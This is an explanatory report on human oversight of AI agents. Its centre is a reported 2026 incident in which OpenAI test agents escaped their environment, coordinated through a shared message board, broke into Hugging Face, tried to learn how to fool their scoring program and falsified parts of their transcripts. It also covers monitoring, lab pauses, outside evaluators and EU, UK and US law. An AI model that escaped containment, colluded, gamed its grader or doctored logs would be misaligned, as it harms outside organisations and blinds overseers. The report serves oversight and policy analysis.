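If one person catches a share d of harmful actions, two people who judge independently will catch

1 − (1 − d)²

between them, provided that either can stop the action. Two reviewers who each catch 54% would together catch 79%. At the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers managed, two would catch only 25%. Wrong refusals add up in the same way, so if each blocks 5% of harmless actions, together they block almost 10%. The agent also has to wait for the slower of the two.

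Reviewers' misses are rarely independent, because a danger that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for others. No published experiment seems to have measured how much a second person adds when reviewing an agent's actions. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's comparison of people and software, in which testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer had missed. If a second person did equally badly on the first person's misses, two people would catch about 18% of dangerous commands, rather than the 25% expected if their misses were independent, at twice the cost of one reviewer. Working side by side may not help, since searching in pairs did not reduce misses in the visual search experiments described earlier.

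A second reviewer is likely to help more if he knows something the first does not. For "backup_old", that could be the employee responsible for customer records, who might recognise the folder at once. He should see the files themselves and decide before he learns whether the administrator approved. Otherwise the same misleading summary, or her approval, could sway him too. An approver who doesn't answer to the user also offers some protection when the user is the attacker.

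## Decisions to pause an agent, a training run or a release

A company that develops AI models has checkpoints that an ordinary user lacks. It can halt thousands of agents at once, stop training a model, or withhold a finished model from the public. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic between them used all three powers after agents they were testing broke into other organisations' computers. No criminal was directing the agents, and nobody at either company had asked for the attacks.

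### Why single approvals are not enough

A harness asks for approval only when an action matches a rule, so someone has to foresee that kind of action. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents working on separate tasks began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. OpenAI had given them access to the service for another purpose, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A person approving each note would have seen a few harmless words, because the danger came from many agents pooling what they had learned.

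Large numbers also make rare behaviour likely. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

If the agents can communicate, one success may be enough for all of them.

Agents also act faster than people can read. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, recorded 17,613 actions by the OpenAI agents that attacked it between 9 and 13 July, according to Dubach's online summary of Hugging Face's findings. One person spending 20 seconds on each action would need about 98 hours to approve them all, roughly as long as the attack lasted. Someone supervising agents on this scale has to watch for patterns across many runs and be able to stop them all.

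### The Hugging Face incident, decision by decision

OpenAI was measuring how well agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards its customers' agents run with, so the main protection left was an environment meant to keep the test agents off the internet.

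Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' task set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

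The table follows what people knew and decided, mostly according to OpenAI's report.

| Date (2026) | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response were still unaware of the message board in early July |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
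| 5 July | After a second alert, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI had closed the weaknesses it knew about | It resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8–13 July | Agents left the test environment on 8 July and entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July; OpenAI did not notice | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
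| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to check on its own data |
| 19–20 July | A third alert led OpenAI to credentials taken from Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |
| 21–29 July | OpenAI knew which models were involved | It disclosed the incident and shut down that family of research models |

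OpenAI stopped the evaluation 12 days after the agents got out. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion a week earlier, about two days after the agents entered its live systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had also reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible.

The most damaging delay came from a decision to let the run continue for more than a week after responders had correctly traced an alert to the evaluation. OpenAI's monitoring had raised the alert on 27 June, a day after agents first took control of the internal service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alert as one of several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The decision is easier to understand because a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce activity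 that looks like hacking. Staff needed a rule that separated attacks on the test's targets from attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI acted on 5 July but treated the problem mainly as a software flaw. It repaired the service and restarted the evaluations two days later, with the same impossible tasks and with agents still inclined to look for a way around them. The agents found another way out the next day.

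Outsiders can check only part of this account. Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free computing for their experiments. They examined what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat, so the explanation of the June decision comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

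Wijk and colleagues evaluated agent transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, so that a transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. All the falsification they saw was small in scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. A company that relies on transcripts to decide when to stop a run needs a record that the agent cannot edit.

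### Longer delays elsewhere

Twelve days was quick compared with other cases in 2026, several of which are listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests that dated back to April, up to three or four months before the disclosure. Anthropic had discovered the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, and Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. In another case, agents gained access in June to a portal belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, but the government only heard about it in September.

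These delays are measured up to disclosure, while OpenAI's 12 days ended when it stopped the agents. A test may have finished long before anyone discovered what had happened in it, so the figures do not show that the other companies let agents run for months. But an affected organisation can't change its passwords or look for damage until someone tells it. A review like Anthropic's would also take one person more than a year of full-time work, since reading 141,000 runs at one minute each takes 2,350 hours.

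An outside organisation may see an attack but be unable to tell whose agent is responsible. When agents tried to get into a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce noted similarities to earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to them. Developers hold the records that could settle such questions. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

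### Stopping first and investigating afterwards

After the incident, OpenAI changed what its staff should do when they are unsure whether an alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Software that monitors the agents should alert people within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

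Let p be the probability that an alert is real, D the damage per hour if it is, and C the hourly cost of a pause. Pausing during the investigation is worthwhile when

p × D > C.

If a pause costs $5,000 an hour and a real escape would do $500,000 of damage an hour, staff should pause whenever the probability of an escape exceeds 1%. These figures are invented, but they show why staff need not believe an escape is likely before they stop a run. As with approvals of single actions, the damage estimate, D, has to include losses to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

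The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the model's own computing use. OpenAI says that, had it been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The company made this claim in hindsight, about its own product. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not happen in June. OpenAI is therefore building tools that automatically end an evaluation if the people alerted don't respond.

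Even a response within an hour would leave time for harm. The agents averaged roughly 150 recorded actions an hour against Hugging Face, and their real pace was probably much higher at the peak. A pause therefore works best as a backup to isolation and narrow permissions.

OpenAI also ran its automated reviewer on some of the July transcripts. In these early experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This suggests companies should keep such a reviewer running when they turn off other safeguards for a test, as long as the reviewer doesn't block the skill being measured.

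### The pauses that followed

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This stage of training rewards successful attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. During the pause it made its research environments more secure and expanded its monitoring.

A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of the strengthened environments. They succeeded in places by finding previously unknown flaws. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. This restart had a better basis than the one on 7 July, because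 OpenAI had looked for ways out that its agents had not yet used.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks during testing. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users what it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation.

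Anthropic's main pause came later and did not follow a particular incident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to research more capable successors.

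Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects while it delays pretraining its next model, and that it will extend the delay if its safety and security work is not good enough by January. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving over 100 more. It has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

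| Decision | Length | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in August | Training has resumed |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The hold has ended |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 11 days from September | Training has resumed |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent | GPT-6.2 Astra has replaced it |
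| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | In force until January at the earliest |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new advanced models | No announced end date | In force |

### Criteria that companies write for themselves

A company can decide what would make it stop in advance, while no deadline is pressing. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains the higher of the framework's two cybersecurity thresholds. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI must then halt development until it specifies safeguards that meet a matching standard.

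OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at this level on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model at the same level, to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers. These releases are consistent with the framework, which requires safeguards but doesn't ban such models. So reaching this level stops a model only for as long as OpenAI judges its own safeguards inadequate.

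The threshold is also based on what a model can do, but OpenAI said it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. A useful stopping rule would cover both, for example by including a limit on how often a model oversteps its permissions in tests.

A company can also rewrite its criteria. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more capable models, and weakened its pledge to pause. Nine months later it delayed a training run anyway. The delay shows that Anthropic can pause without a firm promise, but the weaker pledge makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to account if it decides not to pause next time.

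### Commercial pressure

Pausing was expensive for both companies. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research in August, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while competing closely with Anthropic for business customers. Amodei described Anthropic's delays as costly.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose after Amodei announced the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay on the site Tech Trenches, puts the rise at about 7% but notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the delay may not explain it. The essay also points out that Anthropic had disclosed the delay on 26 October, in its stock market listing documents. Those documents listed the delay among the risks to investors, and a month later Amodei presented it as a safety measure. The filing is also a reason to believe the delay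 is real, since false statements to investors carry legal penalties.

The training pauses that have ended lasted about two weeks, and Anthropic's is planned to last at least six weeks. Anthropic also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what either company would do if safety required a year-long pause while a rival moved ahead.

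### Who should decide

The practical argument for leaving these decisions to the labs is that their staff know what a run was meant to do and can stop it within minutes, while an outside authority would first have to learn about the problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that a company can't publish everything relevant to its safety decisions, because some of it would help attackers or competitors.

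Amodei also argues that a careful company does more good by competing than by stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes that a leading company can draw others towards safer practices, because recruits and customers reward such practices. He also proposes a law that would let authorities block the training or release of models that fail safety standards, so that the labs would not have the final say. He presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a start.

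Critics doubt that voluntary steps achieve much in the meantime. According to Tech Trenches, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The essay compares the 14-day wait to a written instruction that a coding agent can ignore. The comparison is fair because Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, so it may use the new model during the wait.

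In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects to Anthropic's strategy of racing to build more capable models because it encourages rivals to race as well. He considers even the company's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can influence others without being in the lead. This weakens the argument for staying in the lead, though Amodei maintains that a leading company has more influence.

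### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators could address some of these criticisms. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them access similar to an employee's so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

The arrangement began in October with six people from METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. METR's staff have office space and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' design. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the withheld text. Other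 evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

In a pilot review at OpenAI, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses relevant to stopping agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

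Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagree about how much this access achieves. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes it as the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He contrasts this with large banks, which have teams of resident examiners and decades of practice behind them. Reuters also raises the concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

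METR may also need more time for its inquiries than companies have given it. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to establish whether particular training caused an agent's misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, while its team and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI.

Amodei describes the evaluators' role as verifying, assessing and reporting, which leaves the decision to stop with Anthropic. The evaluators could still make the company's pause easier to check. If Anthropic gave METR its planned start date for pretraining and its conditions for going ahead, METR could publish whether the company had met those conditions when training began.

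## What the law requires of human oversight

The most detailed legal duty of human oversight is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. Article 14 applies only to systems the Act classifies as "high-risk". These include software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit, but not most coding agents, even if they can delete data.

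### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting. The provider can build an oversight measure into the system, such as a pause before each rejection letter, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review of rejected applicants.

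The fourth paragraph lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The table applies this list to an agent that screens job applications, following the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example in hiring | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The recruiter knows that the agent misreads scanned CVs | How much time she gets for monitoring |
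| Remain aware of automation bias | Her training covers the tendency to accept the agent's ranking | Whether awareness changes her decisions |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 is a rank, not a chance of success | How good the explanation must be |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She puts a rejected applicant back on the shortlist | Whether her manager tolerates the delay |
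| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She halts the agent before it sends the rejections | What counts as safe halfway through a task |

The list is broad, but the provider has to enable these things only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 sets no minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch. An employer could train recruiters about automation bias and still not know whether they notice mistakes. Overseers may also fail to use their power to refuse, as when Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

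The "safe state" requirement matters more for agents than for software that only gives advice. If an agent is moving personnel files between two systems, stopping it after it has deleted the old copy but before it has written the new one could lose the files. The provider has to plan for this, for example by having the agent delete nothing until it has checked the new copy.

Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a guideline on how to apply Article 14.

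A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Those are the settings where someone is most likely to lose their liberty because of a false match. The article also doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer, although a second check adds much less if the judgements aren't independent.

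### Which agents count as high-risk

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover them. In *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, Bertuzzi (2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition of an AI system may miss what agents do autonomously. The definition lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of output, but not actions. The Commission still seems to have the better argument, because the list is not exhaustive and every tool call begins as output from a model.

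A system can be high-risk under the Act because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The list covers uses in eight areas, including employment, essential services, policing and critical infrastructure. Freeing disk space on an ordinary company server is not on the list, so Article 14 does not cover the administrator's agent, even if the agent can destroy every customer record. Article 14 would probably not have covered the coding agents that deleted Lemkin's, Crane's and Craig's data either. It does cover a tool that ranks five job applicants' CVs, because that is a listed employment use.

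The Commission notes that, under another part of the Act, a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it poses "systemic risk". If it does, the company that supplies it must manage that risk.

A high-risk AI system must have human oversight, but adding a human checkpoint does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement has "no effect" on the basic classification because it can't change the system's purpose.

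Systems that do minor work within a listed use can qualify for a limited exemption. It covers narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, improvements to finished human work, and checks for unusual patterns in past decisions. A person's role can help to show that the system's task is minor. But a system never qualifies if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or reliability.

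The European Commission's *Employment* gives examples of exempt and high-risk hiring tools. Software that schedules interviews or confirms that an applicant belongs to the bar is exempt. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. A background-check tool is also high-risk because, although a human review formally takes place, applicants whom the tool flags may drop out before anyone reads their file.

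Under the draft, a provider also can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the work among several agents. Agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, even if some would be exempt on their own.

General-purpose agents could also be covered. If a provider markets an agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting job applicants. A deployer can also take on the provider's duties by putting a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use, as an employer might with an ordinary office agent.

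In lending, an agent that assesses people for personal loans is high-risk, but one that examines only companies' accounts is not. Under the draft, even checking a business owner who backs a loan to the company is not high-risk.

All of this guidance is provisional. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the final version is planned for the end of 2026. Even that version will not bind courts, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

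### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus delayed them. EU legislators signed it on 8 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and it took effect on 27 July. The duties for Annex III systems, which the National Law Review notes include those for employment and credit assessment, now begin on 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

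Article 14 does not yet apply to hiring or lending agents in December 2026. Some will remain exempt for longer, because systems on the market before the cut-off are covered only once their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Providers update agents often, so how long existing agents remain exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

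### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the refusal of an online credit application.

The right does not apply if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. Unlike Article 14, which requires systems to be designed so that people can supervise them, Article 22 gives the applicant rights to invoke against the company.

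Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve" on everything the software proposes. In 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, European data protection authorities stated that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, oversight must be meaningful, so the overseer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

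Courts have looked at how much human reviewers contributed to decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a dispute between Uber and drivers whose accounts it had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber claimed that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no proof that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Having a loan officer at the end of the process doesn't change this if the score nearly always settles the outcome.

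A loan officer may have a high approval rate whether or not her review is real. A regulator would learn more from the cases in which she disagreed with the agent, the time she spent on each file, and whether she had information the agent lacked.

The United Kingdom has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main changes took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act lets companies automate more decisions than before, provided they offer an explanation, a chance to object and human intervention on request. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, also lets people refuse solely automated decisions that have a major effect on them.

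### Rules written for agents

None of these privacy laws was designed for software that acts over hours. In January 2026, Singapore published the first government framework devoted to such systems, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and permissions before deployment, name the people accountable for it, install technical controls, and prepare its users. It recommends human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions. Unlike Article 14, it also advises companies to check regularly that human oversight still works. The framework is voluntary and carries no penalties.

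Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, supports a more specific framework for finance, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. The Business Times describes it as detailed guidance on how to authorise an agent's actions, record them and pass them to a person for review. The regulator's general guidelines on AI risk ask banks to apply controls in proportion to their exposure, so moving a file can require lighter controls than moving a customer's savings.

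No US federal statute requires a person to approve an AI agent's actions. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for AI agents, but its standards are voluntary. Older laws still apply to the results of an agent's actions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, requires a lender to give a rejected applicant the specific reasons, whether a person or an agent made the decision.

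International work is at a similar stage. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list human oversight and interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents' risks, and note that governance of these systems is only beginning to emerge. They also find that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects. A rule that applies to only one of these will leave gaps.

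### State law in the United States

California has come closest to defining what counts as a real human decision. Its privacy regulations on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, including hiring, firing and lending. A business's technology falls outside this category only if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use technology covered by the rules must comply by 1 January 2027. They must tell people about it and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

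These conditions resemble the European guidelines of 2018, but they create a different incentive. Genuine human review exempts a hiring tool from these California rules, so employers have a reason to provide it and also a reason to exaggerate it. Under the EU's AI Act, a hiring tool stays in the high-risk category even with human review.

California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone is narrower because it applies only to employers and only to firing. Its effect will depend on how much a manager must contribute before a decision no longer counts as made by AI alone.

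Illinois law focuses on results. Since January 2026, the state's Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and has required them to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions. An employer can violate the ban on discrimination even if a careful person approves every decision, because discrimination may appear only in the pattern across hundreds of cases.

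### Who answers when an agent acts

An AI agent can't be sued, own property or pay damages, so someone else has to answer for the harm it does. Companies have occasionally tried to avoid that responsibility.

A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. A chatbot on the airline's website had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but the airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had negligently misinformed Moffatt, and ordered it to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

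The decision binds no other court, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. But its reasoning extends easily to agents. If a company is responsible for what its software tells customers, it would be hard to argue that the company isn't responsible for what the software does to them. A California statute has barred a related defence since January 2026. Defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

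The user may also be liable to the other party in a transaction. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. If the administrator's agent orders the wrong storage, her employer will probably owe the seller the price and have to rely on the returns policy. A spending cap therefore provides legal as well as technical protection.

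A user's approval does not necessarily make an agent's actions lawful. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026 against a shopping agent that logged into customers' Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that it did so with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court then put the order on hold, so the question remains unsettled. If her view prevails, a user who approves every action the agent takes could still be approving unauthorised access.

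Suppliers can face claims too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that screening software sold by Workday discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him sue Workday directly, on the theory that it was legally the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 the court allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

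After most accidents, those who suffer losses claim against the companies they have contracts with. The car rental firms that lost their bookings would first claim against PocketOS, which had promised them a working service. PocketOS could then claim against the suppliers of the coding tool, the model and the database, subject to any limits on liability it had accepted. Steptoe, a law firm, points out that traditional liability rules assume clearly defined roles, and that adaptive, decentralised agents blur them. The PocketOS deletion had several causes, so each company could plausibly blame another.

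A revised EU directive on product liability will make some claims easier. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless, only that a defect caused the damage. It covers lost data unless the data was used for professional purposes. Someone whose agent deleted family photographs might have a claim, but PocketOS would not. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

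### Green's case against oversight mandates

If the law holds a company responsible, the company has an interest in showing that a person was watching. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, considers this a danger of oversight laws in general. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithmic decisions.

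His argument has an empirical part and a political one. Empirically, people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They sometimes defer to it and sometimes override it, and their overrides often make the results worse. The reasons are partly practical. In *Green*, a university news item, Hindi (2025) quotes him on overseers who are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

Politically, a mandate for human oversight can make it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm and harder to hold anyone senior responsible for it. When a government agency wants to use an algorithm that critics consider inaccurate or unfair, it can add a human reviewer. The policy treats this as a safeguard, so the critics' objection loses its force even though the algorithm is no better. If the algorithm later harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who had the power to override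 it.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show by experiment that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Defenders of the AI Act can fairly reply that it doesn't treat a person as the only safeguard. Article 14 places duties on the company that designs the system, the Act has separate requirements on data quality and accuracy, and under the draft guidelines a provider can't have a system classed as low-risk just by adding a human reviewer. These rules don't establish that human oversight works in practice, because a provider can equip overseers with everything on the Article 14 list without measuring whether they catch errors.

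Others value human involvement for reasons unrelated to how often reviewers catch errors. A rejected borrower may want to explain a missed payment to someone who can change the decision, and Article 22 protects that opportunity even if the reviewer is fallible. Green's evidence does not count against this kind of review. But an appeal helps only people who know to ask for one, and it differs from having a person approve every decision before the applicant hears about it.

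Requiring proof that oversight works also has problems. Green wrote about governments, and a private lender has no public to approve its plans. Testing costs money, which favours large companies, and a deployer that designs its own test can make it easy to pass. In The Business Times, Wei You Pan of MongoDB has suggested a lighter requirement, that banks be able to explain what risk each checkpoint controls. An explanation costs less than a test, but it is also much easier to produce for a checkpoint that doesn't work.

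### One hiring agent under these rules

Suppose a Dutch employer receives 2,000 applications for a graduate programme. An agent scores each applicant, shortlists 100, drafts rejections for the other 1,900 and schedules the interviews. A recruiter must approve the rejections before the agent sends them, and she has one working day to do so.

The AI Act classifies the agent as high-risk because it ranks candidates. It also profiles them, so no exemption is available. Scheduling alone would be exempt, but here it is part of a larger system that selects people. From December 2027, unless the grace period for older systems applies, the recruiter must be able to understand the scores, override them and stop the agent. Her employer could give her these abilities but only 15 seconds for each rejection.

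The GDPR applies to the same agent today. Fifteen seconds is hardly enough to consider all the relevant data, so a court could well conclude that the agent alone decided. Spending three minutes on each application would give the employer a better case but take 95 hours. The employer could instead argue that automation is necessary for entering into a contract. The 2018 guidelines allow this for some employers with tens of thousands of applications, though an employer with 2,000 has a weaker case. The employer would then have to offer human review on request. If 5% of the rejected applicants asked for a review, at 20 minutes each, this would take about 32 hours.

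Now suppose 400 of the applicants have a long career gap, and the agent has learned to mark applicants down for this. It shortlists 96 of the 1,600 people without a gap (6%) and four of the 400 with one (1%). The recruiter sees one rejection at a time, each with a plausible reason, so she cannot notice that the rates differ by a factor of six. If most of the 400 are women who took time off to care for children, the employer may be discriminating on grounds of sex. As Green's argument predicts, she has signed all 1,900 rejections. Comparing the shortlisting rates would have revealed the pattern in minutes.

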